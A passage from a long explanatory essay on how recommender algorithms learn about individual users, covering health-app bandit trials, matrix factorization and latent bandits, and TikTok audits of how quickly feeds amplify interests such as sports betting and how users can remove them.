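Delayed outcomes slow learning further. If success means that Tom is still using the app next week, he supplies one observation a week, and 1,360 observations would take 26 years. He may also see more than a thousand videos in that week, and his return doesn't show which ones brought him back. HeartSteps used a shortcut to handle delayed effects, much as Pinterest does with saved images. It kept a running count of recent suggestions, with each one losing 5% of its weight at every decision point, and used the count to estimate how much another suggestion would reduce the person's later activity.

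The shortcut reacted slowly. One pilot participant responded well until about 10 July, when the estimated benefit of suggestions began to fall. The algorithm didn't start to cut back on suggestions until about 16 July, about 30 decision points later. For another participant, the estimated benefit fell below zero, but the algorithm kept sending suggestions with a probability of 20 to 40%. Liao and colleagues judged this too high and began revising the algorithm.

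These problems arise partly because each trial changes the person. Tom's reactions to his first and sixtieth betting clips aren't two samples of the same response, because by the sixtieth he may be bored or may have started gambling again. An algorithm that learns a video game can restart from the same position a million times, but nobody can return Tom to the state he was in before the clips. The system therefore has no data on how he would have behaved with a different feed.

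Tom can also leave. Zhou and Brunskill (2016), in *Latent Contextual Bandits and their Application to Personalized Recommendations for New Users*, warn that learning about each new user separately may take an enormous number of interactions, and that the user may become frustrated and stop using the system. If betting clips are bad for Tom, the harm begins when the system first tries them on him, before it has learned anything.

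### Could the personalization be chance?

HeartSteps chose at random whether to send each suggestion, with probabilities that depended on what it had learned. This randomness can make a graph of the algorithm's estimates look like steady learning, because the estimated benefit rises if someone happens to be active after a few suggestions.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Did we personalize?*, using data from 91 HeartSteps users. For each user, they fitted a model of step counts, removed the effect of suggestions from it, and reran the algorithm 500 times on the simulated person. Since suggestions made no difference in these reruns, anything the algorithm seemed to learn about their benefit was an illusion.

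The main analysis covered the 63 users with enough usable data. For 18 of them, the algorithm's estimates pointed the same way at least 90% of the time, which looked like personalization. But in about 20% of the reruns, at least as many users met that threshold by chance.

The details are more favourable to the algorithm. It had consistently estimated that suggestions helped 17 of the 18 users, and none of the 500 reruns produced that many such users. Ghosh and colleagues also compared each of the 18 with reruns for the same person and found that 13 of the patterns were unlikely to be chance.

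They also tested whether the algorithm had learned when to send suggestions. For 39 of 60 users, its estimates depended consistently on how regular the person's activity at that time of day had been over the past week, a result that no rerun matched. Location also passed this test. Engagement with the app, which the designers had expected to matter, failed because chance alone produced more apparent patterns than the real trial.

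Ghosh and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory, and it relies on their model of step counts being roughly right. It also shows less about individual differences than the word "personalize" suggests. Nearly all the users with consistent estimates seemed to benefit from suggestions, and most of the 39 seemed to respond better when their activity had been regular. The algorithm may have learned the same general facts about people separately from each user. In the terms used earlier, it may have learned m(a), the average effect on everyone, rather than d, the part particular to one person.

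If people respond alike, learning about each person separately wastes data. Trella, Zhang and colleagues therefore pooled everyone's data in Oralytics, an app that prompts dental patients to brush their teeth (*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, 2024). The trial enrolled 79 people, each with 140 decision points (two a day for 70 days). In simulations built from the trial data, the average brushing score was 69.7 with pooling and 69.4 with a separate model for each person. Pooling did slightly better even though the team expected people to respond differently from one another.

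Trella and colleagues also applied the resampling test and found that the algorithm had really learned that an evening prompt helps people who have been brushing poorly, have received few prompts and didn't open the app the day before. It had also learned that a morning prompt does nothing for engaged users who already brush well. Even with data from the whole trial, an apparent benefit of morning prompts for poor brushers was probably due to chance.

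IntelligentPooling combines separate and pooled learning. Like a persuasion profile, it blends a person's own responses with the population average, and it relies less on other people's data when individuals appear to differ a lot. In simulations by Tomkins and colleagues, its regret was 26% lower than that of the existing methods they compared it with. Newer trials still avoid starting from scratch. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses earlier data to prepare an algorithm for about 75 cardiac patients, whom the researchers plan to follow for about 36 weeks each.

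### From notifications to feeds

The health trials probably understate how fast a feed can learn. A HeartSteps participant had about as many decision points in three months as a short-video feed can get in a day. Watch time is also a more direct response, because it begins with the video and depends mostly on it, whereas a step count depends on the weather, meetings and much else the phone can't detect.

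Habituation and drift also apply to feeds, although the trials can't show how strongly. The risk of mistaking chance for learning applies too. If Tom's feed fills with betting clips, an investigator needs to know how often that would happen to someone with no special interest in betting. The same comparison matters for audits of TikTok. HeartSteps made it easier to check for chance results because it recorded the probability behind every decision and kept it strictly between 0 and 1, but an outsider studying a commercial feed has no such record.

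A feed has a harder task than HeartSteps in one respect, because HeartSteps only chose whether to send a suggestion, while a feed chooses from millions of videos and rarely shows anyone the same one twice. If each video were a separate option, K would be in the millions and the system could learn almost nothing about Tom in a lifetime. The calculations for Tom avoided this by treating all betting clips as one option, which assumes the system already knows they belong together. It could learn this from the content of the videos or from other viewers' behaviour. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Bandits Revisited*, note that learning everything during live use generally requires massive amounts of data, and that platforms already hold such data from past users. If those users fall into a small number of latent types, the number of types replaces K, and the system only has to work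 out which type Tom belongs to.

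## How data from similar users shortens the learning

When Tom opens a new account, the platform has no record of his behaviour. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. But the platform has already tried its videos on millions of other people. If earlier users who lingered on the same first few videos as Tom went on to watch betting clips, the system can show him betting clips early. This method, called collaborative filtering, is a form of transfer in which trials on other people replace trials on Tom.

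Zhou and Brunskill call this partial personalization. It falls between giving every new user whatever suits the average user and learning about each new user separately.

### Two responses, two unknowns

The classic method is matrix factorization. Imagine a table with a row for every user, a column for every item, and the user's response in each cell. Most cells are empty, because nobody has seen more than a fraction of the items. The method gives user i a list of d numbers, u_i, and item j another list of d numbers, v_j, and predicts the response as

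r_ij ≈ u_i · v_j = u_i1 v_j1 + u_i2 v_j2 + … + u_id v_jd

A computer adjusts all the numbers until the predictions fit the filled cells, then uses them to predict the empty ones. Nobody labels the d hidden dimensions, though one may match something recognizable, such as an interest in sport. Hong and colleagues used d = 20 to factor a table of film ratings from the MovieLens website, with 1,353 users and 1,124 films. The factorization describes the table's roughly 1.5 million cells with about 50,000 numbers.

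When Tom joins, the platform already has the numbers for every video and lacks only his d numbers. Suppose d is 2 and responses are measured in seconds of watch time above or below the average.

| Video | Item's numbers | Tom's response |
|---|---|---|
| Football highlights | (2, 1) | 9 (observed) |
| Poker tournament | (1, 3) | 17 (observed) |
| Betting clip | (3, 6) | 36 (predicted) |
| Cooking | (1, −1) | −3 (predicted) |

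If Tom's numbers are a and b, the two observations give 2a + b = 9 and a + 3b = 17, so a = 2 and b = 5. The system can then predict that he will watch a betting clip for 36 seconds longer than average, although it has never shown him one.

Without noise, d responses are enough to find d unknowns. Each response has to add new information, so a second video with the numbers (2, 1) would not help, because it would only repeat the first equation. Real responses are noisy, so a system needs more of them. With well-spread videos, the average squared error of its predictions after n responses is about σ²d/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one response. The number of responses needed therefore grows with the number of hidden dimensions, d, rather than with the number of videos in the catalogue. If σ is 40 seconds and d is 20, the system needs 80 responses to make predictions accurate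 to about 20 seconds.

Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2024), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Linear Latent Bandits*, prove a version of this for systems that choose what to show while they learn. If an item has d_A features but people's tastes vary along only d_K hidden dimensions, the bound on regret over n choices for a new user falls from order d_A√n to order d_K√n, provided the platform has data from enough earlier users. In their test on MovieLens data, d_A was 200 and d_K was 18, an elevenfold difference. The advantage shrinks as n approaches the number of earlier users.

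Netflix used matrix factorization about ten years ago. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimate that returning to it would reduce engagement by 4%, and that ranking titles by popularity would reduce it by 12%. The estimates come from a model of two million subscribers' choices, not a live test. If they are right, the older method captured about two-thirds of what Netflix now gains over a popularity ranking. The researchers' own model applies shared parameters to each person's viewing history instead of fitting a separate list of numbers for each person, so a newcomer's first choice can immediately change its estimate of their preferences.

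### Latent bandits, step by step

A latent bandit replaces the hidden dimensions with a limited number of latent types. Each type comes with a prediction of how its members respond to each item, and the system has to work out a new user's type while choosing what to show them. The basic algorithm that Hong and colleagues analyse works as follows.

1. Before Tom arrives, the platform sorts its past users into types and estimates each type's average response to every item.
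2. All the types start out as possibilities for Tom.
3. At each turn, the algorithm compares the predictions of the types that remain. It shows Tom the item with the highest predicted response, and the type behind that prediction becomes its working guess.
4. It adds up the shortfall, which is the predicted response minus the actual one, over all N turns on which that type was the guess. If the shortfall exceeds σ√(6N log n), where n is the total number of choices, it drops the type.

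Suppose the most promising type would finish 70% of make-up tutorials, but Tom finishes only 10%. With n = 400 and σ = 0.5, the permitted shortfall after N videos is about 3√N. Tom's actual shortfall grows by 0.6 per video and passes the limit after about 25 videos. The algorithm then drops that type and moves to the next most promising one. It doesn't have to find Tom's true type, because if he finishes a wrong type's favourite videos as often as predicted, the platform loses no engagement by treating him as that type.

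Hong and colleagues prove that if the predictions for each type are correct, the regret is at most

3|S| + 2σ√(6|S| n log n)

where |S| is the number of types. A type that serves as the guess N times can lose only about 2σ√(6N log n) before the algorithm drops it. The total over all types is largest when the n turns are spread evenly among them, which gives the √(|S|n) in the formula. The number of items, K, doesn't appear at all.

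Learning from scratch gives regret on the order of √(Kn) for K items and n choices. With 20 user types and 1,000 items, learning with types reduces the leading term by a factor of √(1,000/20), or about seven, ignoring constants and logarithms. Those constants and logarithms are not small. For 8,000 choices and σ = 0.5, the full bound for learning with types is about 3,000, while √(Kn) alone is about 2,800. Guarantees for ordinary bandit algorithms also have constants and often logarithms, so the factor of seven is a reasonable comparison of how the two approaches scale, but it doesn't predict how much faster a real feed would learn.

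Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson (2026), in *Latent Order Bandits*, point out a simpler way to shorten the learning by a similar amount. If each type has one favourite item, then at most 20 of the 1,000 items are anybody's favourite. An ordinary bandit that tries only those 20 has much the same worst-case guarantee, so past users' data helps largely by showing which items aren't worth trying.

In simulations, types also help when the system has to estimate them from past data. *Identifiable Latent Bandits* (2024) reports that algorithms using these estimated types settled on good choices substantially faster than algorithms that learned everything during use.

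### Identifying a type in about 40 interactions

Suppose the platform has 20 types, and Tom's type finishes 30% of a certain set of videos while every other type finishes 10%. Each time Tom finishes one of these videos, the odds in favour of his true type over a rival triple (0.3/0.1). Each time he doesn't, they fall by about a fifth (0.7/0.9). Measured in natural logarithms, the average evidence from one response is

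0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.154 nats

This is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that determines how many trials learning from scratch requires. For 95% confidence, the system can allow a total error of 5%, or one in 400 for each of the 20 types. The evidence must therefore reach ln(400), or about 6 nats. At 0.154 nats per interaction, that takes about 40 well-chosen interactions, compared with 1,200 for testing 20 kinds of video from scratch with 60 trials each. On the short-video app that Luo and colleagues studied, a typical user receives 40 videos in about 11 minutes.

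| Types | True type finishes | Rivals finish | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 39 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 10% | 64 |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | 10% | 109 |
| 20 | 15% | 10% | 490 |
| 20 | 30% | 25% | 940 |

The number of types has little effect, because the number of responses needed grows only logarithmically with it. A platform could distinguish a million types with fewer than three times as many responses as it needs for 20, as long as the types remained equally distinct. In practice, finer types resemble one another more closely, and the last two rows show how many more responses the platform then needs.

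The figure of 40 is also an average. Tom may happen to skip videos he would usually finish, and it takes about 110 responses before 95% of people like him have supplied the required evidence. More seriously, the system can't choose the ideal videos without already knowing his type. If each video appealed to a random half of the types, identifying his would take about 90 responses. If each type differed from the rest only in its response to one kind of video, the system would have to search through the kinds and could need a few hundred responses.

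Young and Leith (2023), in *High Accuracy and Low Regret for User-Cold-Start Using Latent Bandits*, tested how well an algorithm can choose informative items. They sorted people into 4 to 32 groups by their ratings of films, books and jokes. Their algorithm estimates the probability that a user belongs to each group. It favours items whose ratings should best identify the group, as long as a mistake about the group would still make its recommendations much worse. With 32 groups and 25 ratings, a version that emphasized exploration identified the right group 91% of the time for films, 80% for books and 85% for jokes. A decision tree, which uses a fixed sequence of questions, did so only 55%, 40% and 34% of the time, because a single unusual rating can permanently send a user down a wrong branch.

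Fewer than 40 responses were enough here partly because a rating carries more information than a record of whether someone finished a video. Young and Leith also simulated the new users, drawing each one's ratings from the statistics of a known group, so no user in the test fell between groups or outside them.

### Which vulnerabilities transfer

The mathematics is the same for a vulnerability as for a taste. The platform may place Tom among former gamblers because he watched harmless videos, such as football and poker, so that even the first betting clip he sees is targeted. When many people share a vulnerability and it leaves similar traces in their behaviour, what the platform learns about it from some users should apply to others as well as anything else it learns.

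A platform can apply what it has learned about a rare vulnerability to new users only if it has seen enough earlier cases. Large platforms have an advantage because a weakness that affects one person in 100,000 affects 10,000 people on a service with a billion users. If each of them has seen one betting clip, the platform has 10,000 responses, and 60 would be enough to detect a large difference. But it must also recognize from their other behaviour that these people belong to the same group. Hong and colleagues divided their MovieLens users into five types, the most their method could fill, and a group as rare as one person in 100,000 would be merged into one of these larger types.

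An experiment at Netflix provides indirect evidence about rare cases. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed the experiment, which covered 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Some subscribers kept the recommender as it was at the start, while others received every improvement Netflix made during the period. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with minimal effect on the most obscure ones. Aridor and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender already matched hits to their audiences well and obscure titles had too few viewers to learn from, while moderately popular titles had enough viewers and were not yet well matched. The experiment concerns rare titles rather than rare people, but a recommender faces the same shortage of data in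 both cases. The results also suggest that recommenders can handle rarer cases as their algorithms improve, because better algorithms can learn from fewer examples.

An idiosyncratic vulnerability doesn't fit any of the types a system has learned from earlier users. For example, a woman might be unable to stop watching videos filmed near the hospital where her son died. A system might group her with bereaved people and show her videos about grief, which could also hold her attention. But no group of earlier users responds to that hospital as she does, so the system could learn her response only from her own behaviour, as slowly as if it had no data from other users. With few such videos in circulation, it might never show her enough of them to learn this.

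Commercial feeds personalize what they show, which can make it harder for platforms to learn users' types from their records. Kausik and colleagues prove that if past recommendations already depended on people's hidden types, sometimes no method can recover the hidden dimensions, even from unlimited data. For example, if a platform had shown betting clips only to people it already took for gamblers, it couldn't learn from its logs how anyone else responds to them. Randomized experiments avoid the problem, and large platforms run many of them. The proof concerns the worst case, and Kausik and colleagues note that their method can still work well on some data in which recommendations depended on hidden types.

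### When the type is wrong

A type is a simplification, so its predictions for a user can be wrong. Suppose they are wrong by up to ε. The system may overrate a poor item by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so it can choose an item that is worse by 2ε, and it can repeat the mistake at every turn. Over n turns, Hong and colleagues' bound therefore gains a term of 2nε. It also gains a term of nδ, where δ is the chance that the errors are larger than ε. If ε is 5 percentage points, these mistakes can reduce the number of finished videos by up to 40 over a day of 400 videos.

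This term grows in proportion to n, while the other terms of the bound grow with the square root of n, apart from logarithms. Starting from other users' data can therefore end up worse than learning from scratch. For 20 types and 1,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee for types becomes worse than the guarantee for learning from scratch after about 74,000 videos if ε is 5 points. That is six months at 400 videos a day. If ε is 20 points, as it might be for someone who fits no type, it takes 12 days. These are worst cases, and errors too small to change which item ranks first do no harm.

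Tests on film ratings show the same pattern. Kausik and colleagues found that algorithms that sorted people into clusters did slightly better at first than those that didn't, but then typically kept losing reward at a steady rate. Hong and colleagues found that, for the tenth of users with the worst results, a version of their method that allowed for errors in the types did much better than the version that treated the types as exact.

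Sorting users into types is difficult partly because people with the same preferences can respond with different intensity. In *Latent Preference Bandits*, Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025) give the example of patients who prefer the same treatments but rate their symptoms on different scales, and warn that there may be no small set of types that explains everyone's responses. They therefore let a type specify only the order of a person's preferences. For example, two former gamblers might both prefer betting clips to everything else, although one finishes 60% of them and the other 20%. Grouping users by order instead of finishing rate would keep these two in the same type, and a feed needs only the order to decide what to show first.

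Carlsson and colleagues tested a later version of this idea on 100 MovieLens users, with 19 film genres as the options. When they adjusted the ratings so that each user's order of genres matched that of one of 60 types, the order-based method did best, while the older method's regret kept growing at a constant rate. With users' real average ratings, which didn't exactly match any type's order, the order-based method still beat learning from scratch over 500 choices. A small error remained near the end of 4,000 choices, even with 160 types.

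A commercial recommender doesn't have to stay with the type it first assigned Tom. As his record grows, it can correct that assignment by relying more on his own responses, much as a persuasion profile does. Other people's data then matters most in his first hours or days.

### Field evidence on own history and other people's data

In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) describe an experiment that tested this division of labour on a German news website with more than 20 million visitors a month. From December 2017 to May 2018, the site randomly assigned either an editor or an algorithm to choose the fourth article on the homepage at each visit. For a new reader, the algorithm relied on what other people were currently clicking. As the reader returned, it gave more weight to that person's own clicks.

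The editor's choice got more clicks from readers with up to about three earlier visits, and the algorithm's choice got more from readers with about five or more. By 50 visits, readers clicked on the algorithm's choice 18.5% more often than on the editor's, and further visits added little. In January 2018, a programming error cut the algorithm off from new personal data for six days, and clicks on its choice fell to 11% below the editor's level. The drop was smaller for readers with a long history. A profile of someone's news interests evidently goes out of date within days, although news changes faster than most content.

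Claussen and colleagues also measured how far each reader's habits were from the average. For typical readers, the algorithm matched the editor even without personal data. For unusual readers, it did worse at first but gained more from each reader's own history. After days with more visitors, when the algorithm had more of other people's clicks to learn from, its early recommendations improved only for typical readers. In the published version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) also conclude that the editor does relatively better when readers' preferences vary more.

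An experiment with a search engine seems to suggest the opposite. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German company, which kept its algorithm fixed and changed only how much data from past searches the algorithm could use. The results were not personalized, so all the data came from other people. More data substantially improved the results for rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, but hardly improved them for popular ones.

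The two findings are consistent if learning depends on the number of similar cases. Extra data on a rare query comes from people who wanted the same thing, whereas most of a news site's extra visitors have little in common with an unusual reader. A larger platform therefore learns more about rare vulnerabilities only to the extent that it can identify the few users who share them.

A longer history of each user may make it easier to learn from similar users. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, used data from Yahoo's search engine and found that learning across users was more efficient when the company had more data on each of them. But *No data?* (2020), a study of a vehicle-browsing website, calculated that past behaviour would add little to the value of recommendations, and that the vehicle currently on the screen mattered most. A person scrolling through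 a feed usually doesn't have the kind of narrow purpose that a car shopper has and that one page can reveal.

These studies measured clicks, viewing, profit or the quality of results. They show that a system can predict a person's behaviour by combining their own data with data from similar users, but they didn't test whether people would regret that behaviour.

### Individual exploit or group exploit?

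If the system learned from other former gamblers that betting clips would hold Tom's attention, it has found a group exploit and applied it to him. The system can use their data to estimate g(a), the part of his susceptibility that he shares with the group, but not d_i(a), the part that is his alone. It still needs his own behaviour to place him in the group. The system therefore adapts to Tom individually, even though everything it has learned about him is also true of thousands of others.

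One way to tell whether the system has learned about Tom himself or only about his type is to imagine replacing his record with that of another man of the same type. If Tom's feed stays the same, the system was responding to the type, and if it gets worse, the system had learned something about him in particular. Matrix factorization makes this distinction less clear, because nobody else may have exactly Tom's numbers. But those numbers only measure how strongly he shows patterns that the system found in other people, and the model treats any response that fits none of those patterns as noise.

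The difference hardly matters to Tom, who loses the same evening to betting clips either way, but it matters more to an investigator. A breakdown by age and sex could miss the exploit, because former gamblers aren't a demographic group. The speed of the change can also mislead. If betting clips fill Tom's feed within an hour of his joining, the system may have learned almost everything about their effect before he arrived.

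## The feedback loop between a feed and one user, as measured on TikTok

When a feed shows Tom betting clips because it has grouped him with former gamblers, it then learns from his reactions to those clips. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's choices shape the behaviour it learns from. Much of what outsiders have measured about such loops comes from TikTok, where researchers have used automated accounts and viewing histories donated by real users.

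### The loop and its clocks

The loop runs at several speeds at once. The fastest involves only Tom's own record, which grows with every clip he finishes and can change his next videos without any retraining. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports a short delay even here. TikTok's website loads 5 to 11 videos at a time, so a reaction to one video may come too late to affect the next few.

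The model itself can change within minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, which keeps learning while it is in use. Its servers match each click or like with the data the model used to choose the item, and the training servers use each match to adjust the model straight away. About once a minute, they copy the adjusted embeddings of users and items to the servers that make the recommendations. The network's other weights change more slowly and are copied once a day, when traffic is low. Engineers retrain the whole model on stored data when they change its design.

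Liu and colleagues tested whether more frequent updates improve a model's predictions, using a public record of advertising clicks. The chance that the model scored a clicked advertisement above an ignored one was 79.4% with no updates, 79.7% with updates every five hours and 79.8% with updates every half hour. A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models showed a much larger gain, of 14 to 18%. ByteDance used the system in a product for other companies, so the paper is evidence of what ByteDance's engineers could do in 2022, and TikTok's current design may differ. Product experiments form a still slower loop, which changes the recommender for everyone.

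### How a guess can confirm itself

Suppose Tom would finish 50% of cooking videos and 40% of betting clips. The feed tries ten of each, and by chance he finishes three cooking videos and four betting clips. From then on, the feed shows whichever kind has the higher completion rate. After 100 more betting clips, the log shows that Tom has finished about 44 of 110 betting clips, still 40%, and 3 of 10 cooking videos. The 44 finished clips against 3 look like strong evidence that he prefers betting. The feed doesn't correct its wrong estimate for cooking because it has stopped showing him cooking videos, which can happen when a system explores too little.

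Tom himself didn't change in this example. The loop becomes stronger if what he sees also alters what he wants. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyse a user of this kind. In their simulation, the user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance of a click is

1/(1 + e^(−μ))

μ rises by a small amount δ each time the user clicks the item and falls by δ each time the user ignores it. An item that starts at μ = 0.5 gets clicks 62% of the time, so μ rises more often than it falls. With δ = 0.01, the chance of a click grows to about 98% after 500 showings. For an item that starts at μ = −0.5, the chance falls from 38% to about 2% over the same number of showings.

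Jiang and colleagues call the user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove that, under mild conditions, the user's interest in an item degenerates if the item is shown forever. The interest must have some chance of rising further when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling further when it is below that level. If the changes in interest are also limited in size, and the average change towards the extremes never shrinks towards zero, the interest ends up at one extreme and stays there.

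If people's interests behave like this, the recommender mainly controls how fast those interests degenerate. In the simulation, the recommender showed five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. Under every method except random choice, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Recommenders with exact information about the user's interests caused the fastest change. Two bandit algorithms were slower because they used some of their choices for exploration, and random choice was slowest.

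Exploring with a little random noise made a perfectly informed recommender narrow the user's interests faster, because it turned up items whose appeal grew more quickly than that of the current favourites. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the narrowing. A steady supply of new items stopped it for the bandit algorithms and for random choice, but not for the perfectly informed recommenders.

These results are about an assumed user. Real interests can wear out, and the model treats each item as independent of the others, so in the model watching football never makes a user more interested in betting. Outsiders also can't observe μ in a real person, but they can observe the platform's half of the loop by giving an account a fixed behaviour and recording how the feed responds.

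### How fast the feed picks up an interest

A sock-puppet audit tests a platform with automated accounts that follow a script. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran 42 such accounts between June and August 2024. Some were scripted to favour gaming videos, some food videos and some both. A language model classified each video by its description and hashtags as matching the account's interests or not. If a video matched, the account liked it, watched it again one to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise the account moved on after 5 to 10% of the video. Most accounts watched about 500 videos a day for roughly a week.

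Baumann and colleagues then looked for the point in each run at which matching videos became much more common. On average, this happened after 65.7 videos for accounts interested in gaming, 140 for food and 93.2 for both. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 67.4%, 52.3% and 67.2% of what these accounts saw, respectively. The published version, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), also reports that the increase typically began within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of browsing according to the preprint.

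In the accounts with two interests, gaming made up about 49% of the feed after the onset and food 18%, although the accounts responded to both in the same way. A third of the feed still matched neither interest. The off-topic videos also kept coming at a steady rate. In the gaming accounts, a gaming video followed 68.4% of gaming videos and 67% of other videos, so the topic of one video barely predicted the topic of the next. This looks more like a stable mixture than a spiral towards a single topic, at least over a week.

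The audit had no neutral accounts for comparison, because TikTok detected and removed them. Baumann and colleagues compared each account's later feed with its feed before the onset and with the feeds of accounts that had the other interest. The accounts also sent unusually strong signals, since few people like every gaming video they see and follow everyone who makes one.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used weaker signals and a neutral baseline. They ran TikTok's mobile app on simulated Android phones. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on its topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. It never liked a video or followed anyone. Videos on the account's topic made up 89 of the 200 (44.5%) for cooking and for betting, and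 38% for fitness. On baseline accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and fitness and betting 1.5% each.

Betting therefore rose about thirtyfold and cooking about fivefold, but both ended at the same share. Once the account had shown an interest in a topic, the topic's rarity on the platform did not reduce its share of the feed. If nearly half of Tom's feed were betting clips, it would be very hard to attribute that to chance, since an account with no history saw three in 200.

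The feeds changed after 66 to 140 videos. That is more than the 40 or so well-chosen interactions that would in theory identify one of 20 latent types, but far fewer than the 1,200 needed to test 20 kinds of video from scratch. Few of those videos can have been on the account's topic. Food made up about 3% of the feed in the first four gaming runs, and at that rate a food account would have seen only about four food videos before its feed changed. At the 8.5% that Kaplan and colleagues measured for cooking, it would have seen twelve. Rejections of other videos may have helped the recommender identify the topic, and a like or a follow carries more information than a finished video.

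Topics differ in how strongly the feed personalizes to them, as well as in how common they are. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) ran 68 accounts for 10 to 16 days each in September 2025 and January 2026. The accounts took sides on the flat earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and most of them also responded to cooking videos. A language model used each video's transcript to decide whether it fitted the account. If it did, the account watched, liked and bookmarked it. Personalization was much stronger for cooking than for the contested topics, except US politics. On vaccines and climate change, the feed strongly favoured neutral videos.

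Accounts that behave the same way can get quite different feeds, perhaps because a platform limits some topics or has fewer suitable videos about them. TikTok restricts content about gambling and body image, but betting still reached 44.5% in Kaplan and colleagues' audit.

Researchers have also tested for more plainly harmful content. Amnesty International (2025) set up accounts posing as teenagers in France who were interested in mental health. The feed showed them videos that romanticized suicide within three to four hours. The time to first exposure depends on how common such videos are as well as on what the system has learned, so it isn't directly comparable with the onsets for gaming and food.

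All of these speeds may go out of date. A 2025 study by Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues, cited in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), found that the results of earlier TikTok audits reproduced poorly and were valid only for a short time. Masood and colleagues note that a US entity has acquired TikTok since they collected their data, which is another reason to be careful with results from 2024.

### Trying to get rid of an interest

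Suppose Tom has let betting clips into his feed and now wants them gone. He could skip them or press "Not Interested", which TikTok hides in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. To find out which works better, a researcher would ideally copy Tom and have each copy try a different method.

Kaplan and colleagues found a way to copy an account's viewing history to a new account that had not watched anything. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok's servers about what the original account had watched and skipped, rewrote them to seem to come from the new account, and sent them again. The copy included the 200 feed videos but not the 25 videos from the search.

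The researchers checked the method by making four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos in its feed. They then requested the next 200 videos for each account without reporting any reaction, so that the test wouldn't influence the feed. The original and its clones received statistically indistinguishable numbers of cooking videos, far more than three accounts with no history did. Researchers can therefore restore TikTok's record of a user to an earlier state and repeat an experiment from there.

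In the first experiment, six clones of a cooking account each went through another 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for the two clones that kept watching them, lower than the earlier 44.5%, possibly because the clones lacked the search history. The share was 16% for the two that skipped every cooking video and 4.75% for the two that watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested". The 4.75% share was not significantly different from that of an account with no history.

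The button's advantage was less consistent when Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison five times for each topic. The button beat skipping in three of the five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting. In the other runs, the two methods did about equally well.

The next phase tested what happens when a user stops rejecting a topic. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing the button, one account in each pair started watching the topic again, while its twin kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if the first account then received significantly more of the topic than its twin over the next 200 videos.

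| Topic | Share with no history | Share after showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Skipping therefore gave weak protection. In 11 of 15 runs, the topic came back within 200 videos, about half a day's viewing for a typical user of the short-video app that Luo and colleagues studied. The button roughly halved the number of relapses.

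The lower figures for betting may understate the risk of relapse. An account can resume watching betting clips only when one appears, and at a rate of 1.5%, 200 videos contain about three. With so few chances, a relapse would start more slowly and be harder to detect.

The word "relapse" also implies that the feed retains an old interest and returns to it readily, which this comparison can't establish. An account that had never watched a cooking video would also receive more of them once it started. Testing whether the feed retains old interests would have required a third account that took up the topic for the first time. The results do show that a rejection isn't permanent and that renewed watching can override it, so for Tom, one evening of watching might undo an afternoon of skipping.

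### What real users' histories add

Unlike Tom, the betting accounts were bots programmed to watch every betting clip, and they had no wish to stop. Audits with bots can measure how fast a feed detects an interest, but not whether it exploits a human weakness. That also depends on whether a person who wants to avoid betting clips would keep watching them and regret it.

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, studied what people actually did on TikTok. They used histories donated by 347 people, who had obtained them under the European law that gives users the right to a copy of their data. They analysed the first 1,000 videos of 220 users. They counted a video as personalized if, for example, the user had liked one of the previous 50 videos or watched it to the end, and the new video shared a hashtag with it.

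By this measure, slightly more than half of the videos were personalized, but some matches occur by chance. When Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled videos between users, 20% still counted as personalized, as did 31% of the videos shown to bots that behaved at random. They concluded that TikTok was using what it had inferred about people's interests in 30 to 50% of recommendations. The share levelled off after about 100 videos, which fits how quickly feeds adapted in the later audits.

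Users with the most personalized feeds liked 14% of their videos and got 30% from accounts they followed, compared with 3% and 2% for users with the least personalized feeds. Vombatkere and colleagues regard liking and following as the main drivers of personalization. But they also use likes and follows to define which videos are personalized, so people who like more videos will appear to have more personalized feeds even if TikTok ignores their likes.

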